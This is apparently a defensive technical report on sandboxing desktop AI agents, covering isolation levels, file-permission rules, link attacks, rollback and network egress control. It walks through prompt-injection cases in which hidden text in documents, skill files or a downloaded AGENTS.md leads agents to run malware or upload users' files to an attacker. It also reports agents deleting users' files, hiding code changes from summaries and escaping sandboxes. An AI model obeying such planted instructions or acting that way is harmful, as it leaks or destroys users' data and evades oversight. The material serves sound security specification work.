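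The requirement has two gaps that changing its figures won't close. First, if the designer grants access to the whole Documents folder, the agent can read her tax return and the product still passes, so a specification also needs a rule on how much a single grant may cover. Second, the requirement covers only files. The operating system can stop the agent from opening the mail program, but once the program is open, file permissions can't restrict the agent to emailing only the accountant. A component that can read the recipient's address before the message is sent has to enforce that limit.

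## Choosing and specifying a sandbox

The choice of sandbox determines which software enforces a limit like the one on the designer's files. The options range from a rule inside the operating system, which takes effect almost at once, to a rented computer that the provider wipes after every session. They differ in what would have to fail before a hijacked agent could escape, and in how much of the user's desktop the agent can reach when the sandbox is working.

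### Six levels of isolation

A process sandbox is the lightest option. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request a program makes to open a file or a network connection. Under a process sandbox, it also applies a profile of what the program may use, and any programs the agent starts inherit the same limits. On macOS, the mechanism is called Seatbelt. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives the program a view of the machine that omits folders outside the profile. The Windows equivalent, AppContainer, runs the program under an identity with very few rights of its own. In all three, the program shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel could let the agent escape the sandbox.

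The next option is a separate account with its own login session. The kernel then applies the same permissions that keep family members who share a computer out of each other's files. Microsoft chose this for its October 2025 preview and gave the agent's account its own desktop. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes an agent with access to some of the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop or Pictures, and to anything open to all accounts on the machine. If Documents had been shared this way, the designer's agent could still have read her tax return from its separate account.

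A container packages a program with its own file system but normally runs it on the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. This user-space kernel handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. To escape, an attacker would have to compromise the user-space kernel and then exploit the host through those requests. gVisor runs only Linux programs and slows down those that make many system calls, so it is more useful on a server than on a designer's laptop.

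A virtual machine has a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor uses processor features to divide one computer into several, and it separates this guest system from the host. An agent that becomes administrator in the guest can switch off any limit that the guest's kernel enforces, but it gains no rights over the host's files unless it exploits a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices that connect the two systems. The drawbacks are that a virtual machine starts slowly, needs memory for a second operating system, and lacks the user's usual programs.

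Micro-virtual machines (micro-VMs) keep the hypervisor of a full virtual machine but remove most of its other components. They use a small system image, so they start faster than full virtual machines and more of them fit on one computer. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends them for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, citing research on models developing the ability to escape sandboxes. The small image usually has no desktop, so micro-VMs work well for running scripts the agent has written but poorly for operating a spreadsheet with a mouse.

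A disposable cloud PC runs the agent's whole desktop in a data centre. In Windows 365 for Agents, as Microsoft describes it, administrators prepare a pool of machines, and the service reserves one for each session. The agent signs in with its own account. When the session ends, the service destroys all credentials and tokens and returns the machine to its original state. This removes any malware the agent picked up on that machine, and the user's laptop is never exposed. But the agent can use any company resource that its account can open, and resetting the machine doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

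None of these boundaries is certain to hold. Researchers bypassed the sandboxes of shipped agent products in July 2026. Across Anthropic's products, gVisor, the hypervisors and the standard system-call filter held, but an outgoing proxy that the company wrote itself failed. This is only one vendor's experience, but it suggests checking custom-built components first. It also supports an easy-to-meet requirement that vendors name the component enforcing each limit and say whether they built it.

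### What programs on a desktop share

Process sandboxes work well for coding agents, which mostly run commands. A computer-use agent also has to see windows and click on them, which can make the sandbox almost irrelevant. Suppose the designer's agent runs under a profile that lets it open only the receipts folder, but it can take screenshots of her desktop and send clicks to it. It can't open the tax return directly, but it can double-click it in the file manager, which runs outside the sandbox with all her rights, and then read the document in the next screenshot. The kernel enforces the profile throughout, but the profile doesn't apply to the file manager, which opened the file.

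It helps to write this down. Let D be everything that code inside the sandbox can use directly. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the programs outside that act on requests from inside, whether the requests arrive as clicks, keystrokes or messages, and let P(h) be everything that program h will do in response. The agent's reach is then

R = D ∪ P(h₁) ∪ P(h₂) ∪ …

A sandbox profile limits only D. On a shared desktop, nearly every open program belongs in the list, and P(h) for a file manager or a terminal covers almost everything the user can do. Desktop systems offer few options between full control and no control. On macOS, for example, the accessibility permission that lets a program click and type applies to the whole desktop.

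Four shared resources need explicit rules:

- The clipboard holds whatever the user copied last, which may be a password. An agent that can write to it can also change what she pastes next, such as the account number for a payment.
- Input devices serve whichever window is active. An agent that can send clicks to the user's desktop can click "Allow" on its own permission prompts.
- Windows of other applications appear in a full screenshot, including private messages that have nothing to do with the task. They also give an attacker a place to imitate a trusted program.
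- Logged-in sessions let the agent act in the user's name without knowing a password, as the designer's open mail program did.

A separate session deals with the first three. Microsoft's version keeps the desktop, clipboard, windows and input devices separate from the user's. The company says this mitigates fake interfaces, injected input and leaks between sessions. A virtual machine can do the same if its owner switches off clipboard sharing, which many products offer as a convenience.

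Logins are harder to handle because a new session or virtual machine starts without them, but many tasks need at least one. Once the designer signs the agent in to her mailbox, isolating its desktop no longer protects her mail. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about developers' accounts, noting that a local sandbox can't control whether an identity already logged in to a remote service may change something there.

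The table below assumes that each boundary holds. The start-up costs are relative.

| Level | Start-up cost | Usability | What a compromised agent can still reach | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Very low | The user's own programs and files | What the profile allows; on a shared desktop, whatever the open programs can do | Coding and file work without screen or mouse |
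| Separate session and account | Low | Installed programs, without the user's logins | Folders shared with the account, resources open to all accounts, its own logins | Long tasks in desktop programs while the user works |
| Container with gVisor | Low to moderate | Linux programs only; the user uploads files | Uploaded files and permitted network services | Running generated code on a server |
| Local virtual machine | High | A second system, with folders the user selects | Shared folders, permitted network services, logins made inside | Office work for people who can't judge commands |
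| Micro-VM | Moderate | Usually no desktop | Files passed in and permitted network services | Untrusted code and sensitive data |
| Disposable cloud PC | High, unless a prepared machine is waiting | A full desktop, but files go to the provider | Uploaded files and company resources open to its account | Company tasks that need a desktop |

### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic uses a different level in each of three products, depending on where the agent works and who supervises it. When Claude writes code in a chat on claude.ai, the code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Since nothing runs on the user's computer, the container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. Preparing it for launch was mostly conventional work such as network configuration. The agent can't see local files. For the receipts task, the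 designer would have to upload all forty documents and send the email herself.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the developer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid less attention to the permission prompts, so Anthropic added a process sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap. The sandboxed agent can still read files freely, but it can write only within its workspace and has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which made the agent more convenient to use, but the design has two weak points. The agent can read private files, so only the network limit stops it from sending them off the machine. A privileged process outside the sandbox also decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a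 tired user's click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic decided that its users shouldn't have to judge shell commands. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the host: the one the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user, so no program outside could grant an exception. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, two operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full rights there. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

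With this arrangement, if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, including the agent that might have explained the error. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It describes the effect on security as minimal, because the virtual machine still controls the files and network that the agent's code can use.

The argument is sound for that code but weaker for the loop, which now handles text from strangers in a program on the user's own system. In the first version, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the loop would have gained control of a Linux guest, whereas the same flaw could now expose the user's account. One strength of the first design was that no outside process could make exceptions. Whether that is still true depends on how Anthropic writes and maintains the loop. This may be a reasonable tradeoff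 for a product that can recover from errors, but a tester has to examine one more component.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give the model extra functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, tended to break when it updated, and couldn't work with local databases. Anthropic now treats them as software the user chose to install, and lets administrators decide which to enable. Each server is another h in the formula. A tool server that reads any file on request gives the agent access to every file on the laptop, however good the hypervisor is.

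The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software, which a specification has to make up for in its logging rules.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is an open-source library that lets developers control several kinds of sandbox with one policy format. The developer writes a file that lists what the agent's code may read, write and contact, and whether it may use the clipboard and display. MXC translates this file into the chosen sandbox's controls. Microsoft's announcement of 7 October 2026, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle behind it: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." The announcement gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may read the live server's configuration, but any attempt to change it should fail, even if the model has concluded that a change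 would be the quickest solution.

The library has improved considerably since its June preview. In notes published with the preview code, Microsoft warned that some policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". On Windows, the preview could not yet block particular folders or filter network traffic by destination, and the separate session required a test build of the operating system.

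The October release is generally available, with version 1.0 of the developer kit. The fullest account of it comes from the Russian trade press, where Antipov (2026), in *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки*, lists what developers can now use:

- a process container for Windows, macOS and Linux, built on AppContainer, Seatbelt and bubblewrap
- a session container for Windows 11 only, with its own account, desktop, clipboard and input
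- a container for Linux tools on Windows 11
- cloud PCs through Windows 365

The micro-VM is still experimental. The session container is the most relevant of these for a computer-use agent. In June, Microsoft said that the container's first release would support only non-interactive sessions, but Antipov describes the October version as suitable for agents that work with application windows. Before relying on the container, a buyer should see an agent operate the intended programs in it.

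Central management is arriving more slowly. On 9 October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, would "soon" be able to control process containers. As of the October announcement, separate agent identities through Microsoft's Entra service were also still to come. By 20 November, Nair (2026) had described the first Intune policies for process containers in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*.

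A vendor's statement that its agent "supports MXC" doesn't show which levels of isolation the agent uses. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw already support MXC, but Antipov points out that a tool can integrate with it without using every level. For example, an agent could run its scripts in a process container and still click around the user's own desktop.

MXC's protection also depends on its operating mode. Enforcement mode blocks forbidden actions, and learning mode blocks and records them. Permissive mode only records them, so a product left in it would not prevent any violations. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC)* (2026) recommends a similar audit option for working out what an agent needs, but only with trusted code, because it effectively turns the sandbox off.

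GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has a local sandbox that runs on MXC, and its protection depends on such settings. GitHub (2026) says in its September description of the Copilot app that the sandbox is off by default. If the operating system can't enforce the requested policy, the sandboxed shell stops with an error instead of running unprotected. By October, according to GitHub (2026), organisations could make the sandbox compulsory and set policies that developers cannot weaken. A specification should require a sandboxed shell to stop when its policy can't be enforced, and it should reject a sandbox that users have to find and switch on.

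CodeReport Global warns that MXC's general availability does not certify that it is secure. The developer kit can check whether a computer supports MXC, but the available controls vary between sandboxes and operating systems. Test results should therefore name the MXC version, container type, mode and exact operating system build.

### Requirements for the sandbox

The two designs suggest vendor-neutral requirements. These use the recorded grants G and the published baseline B from the file requirement, but extend both from files to every kind of resource. They aim to limit the agent's reach R at any moment to B plus the grants then in force.

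1. **Denied by default.** When a task starts, the agent's environment can use only the baseline and the resources in current grants. This covers files, network destinations, devices, the clipboard, the screen and other programs. The tester installs the product with its default settings, grants nothing, and runs a script that tries one example of each. Every attempt must fail.

2. **Enforced outside the model.** Software that neither the model nor any code in the sandbox can change enforces each limit, and the vendor names that software. The tester replaces the model with a script that ignores all instructions, and then tries to edit the policy from inside. The limits must stay the same.

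3. **Still holding after a takeover.** Each limit holds even when a process inside the sandbox has full administrator rights. The vendor supplies a test version with an administrator's command line in the sandbox. From there the tester switches off the internal firewall, tries to attach further folders from the host, and repeats the script from the first requirement.

4. **A separate desktop.** The agent has its own clipboard, input and windows, and starts without the user's logged-in sessions. The tester copies a marked phrase and opens a marked window on the user's desktop, and then looks for both from inside. The script also tries to click a permission prompt on the user's side.

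5. **No help from outside.** The vendor lists every program outside the sandbox that acts on the agent's requests, including the agent loop and local tool servers. None may use a resource on the agent's behalf unless the baseline or a current grant covers it. The tester asks each program for a decoy file outside the grants.

6. **Safe failure.** If the product can't enforce a limit, the task doesn't start, or stops if it is already running. The tester disables the sandbox's supporting service, first before a task and then during one, and checks that no further action takes place.

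7. **Nothing left behind.** When a task ends, its processes, temporary files and logins disappear. The tester leaves a program and a marked file in the environment, and looks for them in the next task.

Practical experience also supports the second requirement. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes Microsoft's work on an agent that looks after cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but limited its autonomy, while permanent credentials preserved its autonomy but increased the risk. The team found a better compromise by moving control from the model to the software around it.

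The last requirement slows the agent down. MXC lets a developer reuse one container for consecutive tasks instead of rebuilding it each time, but a product that does this would fail the requirement unless it cleaned the container thoroughly between tasks. The rule is worth the delay for agents that read strangers' documents, because otherwise a program planted during the receipts task could still be running when the designer asks for help with her bank statements.

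The third requirement excludes the most products. A separate account fails it because an administrator can open the files of every account on the machine. A process sandbox might pass the scripted test, because a kernel can apply a profile even to an administrator's programs. But an attacker who gained administrator rights through a kernel flaw would also control the software that enforces the profile. Virtual machines and cloud PCs most clearly meet both this requirement and the one for a separate desktop. Applied strictly, the two requirements together would rule out Microsoft's session container, although it is a large improvement on letting an agent share the user's desktop.

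A drafter can resolve this by defining two levels of conformity, as OWASP's verification standard does with three. The lower level would omit the third requirement and accept a separate session whose account has no administrator rights. It would be enough for tasks on a computer where every file has little value, or on a machine that holds only the agent's work. The higher level would include all seven requirements, and it is the better minimum for a product that will handle strangers' documents on a computer with tax returns and saved passwords. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the stronger boundary is useful even when nobody is attacking.

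At the higher level, the designer's agent would work in a virtual machine that contained the receipts folder and the spreadsheet. If it followed the hidden instruction to find last year's tax return, it would find nothing, because the return isn't on that machine. But the agent would also have no mailbox, and it needs to send an email to finish the task. The designer could sign in to her mail inside the virtual machine, but hidden instructions in the receipts could then lead the agent to use years of her correspondence. A safer design extends the agent's abilities by only one email, using a small program outside the virtual machine that accepts the finished spreadsheet and can send it only to the accountant.

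## Setting limits on file access

A virtual machine protects only the files that the designer leaves outside it. A specification also needs rules on what the agent may do with each shared file, and those rules have to hold even when a file's name is misleading.

### Writing a file rule

A complete rule for granting file access has four parts: agent, location, operation and duration. The earlier format left out the agent. Naming it prevents one agent's permission from extending to another agent on the same computer. The permission also covers every program the named agent starts.

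Operations need exact definitions, because programs combine them in ways that users don't see:

- Reading means opening a file's contents or listing a folder.
- Writing means changing an existing file, including emptying it.
- Creating means adding a new file or folder.
- Deleting means removing a file or folder from its location.

Renaming a file counts as deleting it under the old name and creating it under the new one. If another file already has the new name, renaming deletes that file too. Without this definition, a product could pass a no-deletion test and still let the agent destroy one photo by giving another photo the same name.

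For the receipts task, the rules could be:

| Agent or program | Location | Read | Write | Create | Delete | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts agent | Receipts folder | Yes | No | No | No | Until the task ends, at most 60 minutes |
| Receipts agent | Spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | No | No | Until the task ends, at most 60 minutes |
| Receipts agent | Working folder, empty at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the task ends, at most 60 minutes |
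| Email program outside the virtual machine | Finished spreadsheet | Yes | No | No | No | Until it has sent one email, at most five minutes |
| Either | Any other personal file | No | No | No | No | Always |

The agent needs the working folder because many office programs save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which the rule for the spreadsheet forbids. The agent edits a copy in the working folder, and the product writes the result back to the original. Even an attacker who took over the agent could not change or delete the forty receipts.

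A specification can limit how much a single rule covers by forbidding rules that grant access to a whole drive, a home folder or a standard folder such as Documents. The user then has to choose a subfolder or individual files, which will annoy people who keep everything loose in Documents. The restriction also doesn't protect a bank statement stored in a receipts folder that the agent is allowed to open.

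Rules can also overlap, for instance when one allows a folder and another denies a subfolder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for agents that applies the rule for the nearest enclosing folder. Other systems apply the first matching rule in a list. Either method works, but the two can give opposite results for the same rules, so the vendor should have to state which one the product uses.

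### Defaults in Windows and Cowork

In the December 2025 preview of agent features in Windows, an agent can request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Each agent has a settings page with three choices: "Allow Always", "Ask every time" (the default) and "Never allow". As Microsoft describes them, the choices apply to all six folders together, and access includes reading and writing.

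This keeps the agent out of most of the rest of the user's profile, including the application data where browsers store cookies. But the six folders hold the documents people would most hate to lose. To share the receipts in her Documents folder, the designer would have to approve a request that also exposes her tax return and photos.

Even under "Never allow", the agent can still use folders open to all accounts, such as public user profiles. A tester should look closely at any second drive, because Windows often lets all accounts change files there.

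Anthropic's Cowork mounts the user's chosen folder (makes it appear inside the virtual machine) in one of three modes: read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Companies can also restrict which folders employees may mount. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised agent could still damage the contents of the workspace.

| Setting | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
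| Windows, "Never allow" | The six folders | Folders open to all accounts |
| Windows, "Ask every time" | The six folders until the user agrees | After consent, reading and writing in those folders |
| Windows, "Allow Always" | Most of the profile outside the six folders | The six folders, at any time |
| Cowork, read-only | Everything unmounted; the mounted files' contents and existence | Reading, and so leaks, of anything in the folder |
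| Cowork, read-write without deletion | Everything unmounted; the mounted files' existence | Leaks and overwriting |
| Cowork, read-write | Everything unmounted | Leaks, overwriting and deletion |

The no-delete mode prevents only some of the harm agents do to files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, of which 207 described actual harm or a working attack. Among those 207, overwriting and other unwanted writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. The writes included agents cutting files to zero bytes, which destroys the contents just as deletion does. Most of the reports concern coding agents, and people rarely post about minor trouble, so the proportions may differ for office work. A tester should still check whether an agent in no-delete mode can empty a file or rename one file over another.

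### Names and files

An agent with permission to create files can change which file a path leads to. Suppose a hijacked agent replaces the finished spreadsheet in its working folder with a symbolic link, a small file that redirects any program opening it to another path. The link has the spreadsheet's name but points to the tax return in Documents. The link doesn't work inside the virtual machine, because Documents isn't there. But the email program runs outside the virtual machine with the designer's rights, so it follows the link and sends the tax return to the accountant.

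The email program could prevent this by following the link first, then checking where it leads. Anthropic warns developers that the order matters. Six commercial coding assistants got it wrong in a July 2026 incident. They wrote through a project file that was actually a link to a file in the user's home folder, and their approval dialogs showed only the link's name.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) recounts that incident and describes other ways that checking a file's name can fail to protect the file. A hard link is a second name for the same file. It doesn't point back to the first name, so resolving links doesn't expose it. A rule that protects only .env is also easy to evade on a standard Mac, which ignores letter case in file names and treats .ENV as the same file.

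Timing is harder to deal with. A product may resolve a path correctly, approve it, and then open it a moment later. In between, a background program left by the agent can replace one of the folders along the path with a link, so that the product opens a different file from the one it approved.

Commey's proposal is to approve the file itself and then use only that file. In his macOS prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), the agent runs in a sandbox whose only connection leads to a broker, a trusted program that handles all its requests. To read a file, the broker takes these steps:

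1. It follows any links and finds the file that the request would really open.
2. It records the file's inode number, which identifies the file on disk whatever its name.
3. It applies the rules to the resolved location, and asks a person if the file has more than one hard link.
4. It walks from the workspace to the file one folder at a time, and stops if it meets a link.
5. It compares the inode number with the recorded one, and refuses the read if they differ.

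Programs that the agent starts run in their own sandbox, built from the same rules. They can't start further programs, so no leftover program can swap folders during a later request.

Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker had complete control of the agent. With a list of permitted tools as the only defence, 66 succeeded. Adding a command sandbox like those in current products reduced this to 56. Against ZTAC, two succeeded, and the system held another 14 for a person to review. Both successful attacks sent a disguised secret to a permitted network address, which file rules can't prevent. In a separate test of folder swapping, all ten attempts worked when Commey removed both the step-by-step walk and the ban on starting programs, but none worked with either defence in place.

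Because of its stricter protection, ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, and only four of seven longer workflows. The two weaker configurations completed everything. Each request took about four milliseconds, which a user wouldn't notice. The ban on starting programs is a bigger problem, since it broke a software build and would probably break many desktop applications.

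Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence and tested them on one small programming project without a real agent, so his result of two in 74 is weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed elsewhere. The eight flaws he found in his own system are more useful to a drafter. Seven came from confusing a name with the file it refers to. In one, a script wrote a file into a harmless folder and then gave the folder a protected name, which no rule had anticipated. His system was designed around this problem and still had seven such flaws, so a vendor's statement that its product "checks paths" deserves little trust.

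A requirement could read:

> The product resolves every link to find the file that an operation will affect, then applies its rules to that file and acts only on it. If the name leads to a different file when the operation uses it, the operation must fail. These requirements apply to every program that opens files on the agent's behalf.

The tester tries a symbolic link, a hard link and a change of letter case, each leading to a decoy outside the grants. A script then swaps a folder back and forth while the product makes 1,000 reads, because a timing fault may appear in only a few of them. The tester repeats all these tests on the email program.

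### Files that act as instructions

Besides stored memory, agents in later sessions reload project settings, packaged skills, and notes such as AGENTS.md and Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md. One sentence planted in any of these can therefore influence unrelated tasks. The text remains even if write permission expires after 60 minutes, and wiping the virtual machine doesn't remove it if the file is in a folder mounted from the user's computer.

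Attackers already use these files. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes samples submitted to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. One skill file contained instructions to send API keys to an outside server as "maintenance" and not to tell the user. No scanner flagged it for nearly two months, probably because scanners look for malicious code and the file was ordinary prose. Tenable, a security company, found that a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud searches developers' home folders for the configuration files of AI coding tools and adds a command that runs at every session. NVIDIA describes a malicious software library that, when it detects OpenAI's Codex, writes an AGENTS.md file with instructions to alter the user's code and leave the change out of summaries.

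Ordinary programs can also run files that an agent leaves behind, such as when an editor starts a project's tasks as it opens the folder. Eight of Commey's attacks planted such files, and all eight succeeded against the command sandbox because the developer's own tools later ran the files outside it. ZTAC blocked three of the attacks and held five for review, using rules that list the files such tools look for. Commey concedes that someone has to keep extending that list.

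#### The attack through the Downloads folder

The Downloads folder is a special case because websites can put files in it. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. A coding agent working there had started to install a known malicious JavaScript package when Forever's software stopped it. The instruction to install the package was in a long document that otherwise looked like routine engineering guidelines.

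Forever's researchers then ran the attacker's file in a virtual machine. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, though most attempts used a harmless program in place of the real package. Codex first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command whatever folder the user opened. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file that redirected the agent's traffic to their own server, exposing the user's login token. This attack worked about half the time.

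Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its claims need outside support, which some of them have. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the news site BleepingComputer visited Forever's demonstration page and received an AGENTS.md file. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such files without asking but displayed a notification. Brave asked first. OpenAI's documentation confirms that Codex reads these files before it starts work. Five months earlier, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra had found two unrelated settings files that redirected Claude Code's traffic in much the same way.

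Forever is the only source for the rest. The company couldn't determine how the file reached its customer, so nobody has shown that a website planted it. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that the success rates are unchecked and that the post also serves as advertising. Forever's figures on exposure are unclear. According to its summary for managers, half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants. According to the technical summary, about half of its customers run one inside Downloads, which is a much stronger claim.

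There is enough evidence of this attack route to justify a requirement, even if the percentages are uncertain. KIberblick reports that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md wherever there is no CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach both products.

> The vendor publishes a list of the files that the product loads as instructions or settings. The agent and the programs it starts cannot create, change, rename or delete these files. The product loads each file only after the user has approved its exact contents, and asks for approval again if the contents change. It never loads these files from a folder where a browser saves downloads.

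To test the last sentence, the tester saves an AGENTS.md file to Downloads with a marked phrase in it, starts the agent there, and searches for the phrase in the text the loop sends to the model. The agent could still open the file as an ordinary document and follow any instructions in it, but it would face the same limits as with the twenty-third receipt.

Stored memory needs an exception, because an agent can't store memories without write access. The product can let the agent propose an entry, record which document or message prompted it, and save the entry only if the user approves it. This gives users one more thing to approve, so it will work only if agents propose few entries.

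### Accidental deletion and rollback

Agents can also destroy files when no attacker is involved. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database, which records the case as an allegation, the agent instead deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. A screenshot quoted by Futurism shows the agent's report that it ran a delete command on a folder its script had wrongly treated as empty. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photos were lost, and that they bypassed the Trash because the agent deleted them through the terminal. Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore them from iCloud. All of these accounts originate with Davidov, though the screenshot supports him.

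In *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026), a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a Windows user reports losing more than 30 years of files in early June. Recovery software brought back files that wouldn't open, and a sample photo contained only zeros. Windows had kept no previous versions. This is one person's unverified account, but permanent loss is common in such reports. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users got their files back, 40% involved some permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where they knew how it had reacted.

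A working no-delete mode would have saved the files in both cases. It would also have stopped Davidov's agent from deleting temporary files, which was part of the task he gave it. A rule that let the agent delete only those files would have suited the task better. If the user can't list the files beforehand, the product can move each file the agent deletes to a holding folder that the agent cannot empty.

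Snapshots, which preserve the state of files at a given moment, would have let both users restore everything without outside help. iCloud did roughly this for Davidov, but only because he happened to use it. Windows can also keep earlier versions, but hadn't done so for the Cursor user. A specification should therefore require the product to make its own copies and store them where the agent can't delete them. Git, the version history tool many programmers use, doesn't meet this requirement. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can erase, and it ignores files outside the project.

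YoloFS builds this protection into the file system. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file alone. The agent sees the new version and keeps working, but only the user can commit the changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file that no rule covers, and denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

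Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly destroyed files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, by asking the user before running the command. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but the real files were still intact for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched Claude Code's success rate and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9.

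The 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code each, which made missing files easy to spot. After a long task, the user may face hundreds of changes and commit them all without looking, including a deleted photo folder. YoloFS also runs only on Linux and covers only commands, so a desktop product would have to apply the same method to changes made through application windows. Copies that outlast the user's approval would give her a second chance:

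> Before the agent first changes, renames or deletes a personal file, the product saves a copy that neither the agent nor any program it starts can alter or remove. For 30 days, the user can restore the file without losing her later changes to other files.

The tester runs a script that overwrites, empties, renames and deletes 100 files, half through the terminal and half through an application. The script then tries to destroy the saved copies. Every restored file must match the original exactly.

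The 30-day period is a drafter's choice, and a longer one uses more storage. Keeping a copy also reduces privacy, because a document the designer asks the agent to delete permanently stays on her disk for a month unless the product lets her erase the copy herself.

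## Controlling network access and credentials

Saved copies can restore deleted files, but they can't undo a leak. The receipts agent has to read the receipts, and it can send whatever it reads to any address it can reach. Anthropic warns that this risk applies to every form of isolation that allows outgoing traffic. A specification therefore needs egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses and services the agent's environment may send data to.

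*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and communicate externally or change state. A task that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

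The right one to remove depends on the task:

| Task | What the specification removes | How | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter receipts and email a spreadsheet | Free communication | No network; one email to a fixed address | Falsify amounts |
| Compare prices on the web | Private data | New browser profile without logins; no personal files | Distort the comparison, or learn what the user asked |
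| Change code on a company's own systems | Untrusted content | Only text from known authors | Very little, unless a known author's account falls into the wrong hands |

In the receipts task, the documents are private and come from strangers, so the only condition that can be removed is the third, the agent's ability to send data out. Willison considers it the easiest to remove in general. He distrusts products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

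An agent can also switch combinations during a task. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the web, then permanently loses its outside connection before it opens internal data. The reverse order would be unsafe because the private data would already be in the model's context when the hostile text arrived.

### The Files API case

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post by Johann Rehberger, describes an attack on the code-running tool in Claude's chat product. By default, the tool could contact only a short list of addresses, mostly sites that distribute software packages. The list also included api.anthropic.com, which programs use to reach Anthropic's services. One of those services, the Files API, stores uploaded files in whichever account's API key is sent with the request.

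Rehberger hid instructions in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarize it, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and ran a few lines of code that used Rehberger's key to upload the file to his account. Claude often refused when a key was in plain text, but it complied once he mixed in harmless code, such as a line that printed a greeting.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, the company said that closing it had been a mistake. As a fix, Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's own account.

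Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 with the same address on its list. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the attack working there:

1. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user also uploaded a Word file that posed as a skill. It contained instructions in white one-point type.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
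4. Following the hidden text, Claude sent the largest file to the Files API with the attacker's key.
5. The attacker opened the file, which included parts of social security numbers, and asked Claude questions about it.

Cowork never prompted for approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a separate test, the larger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same gap.

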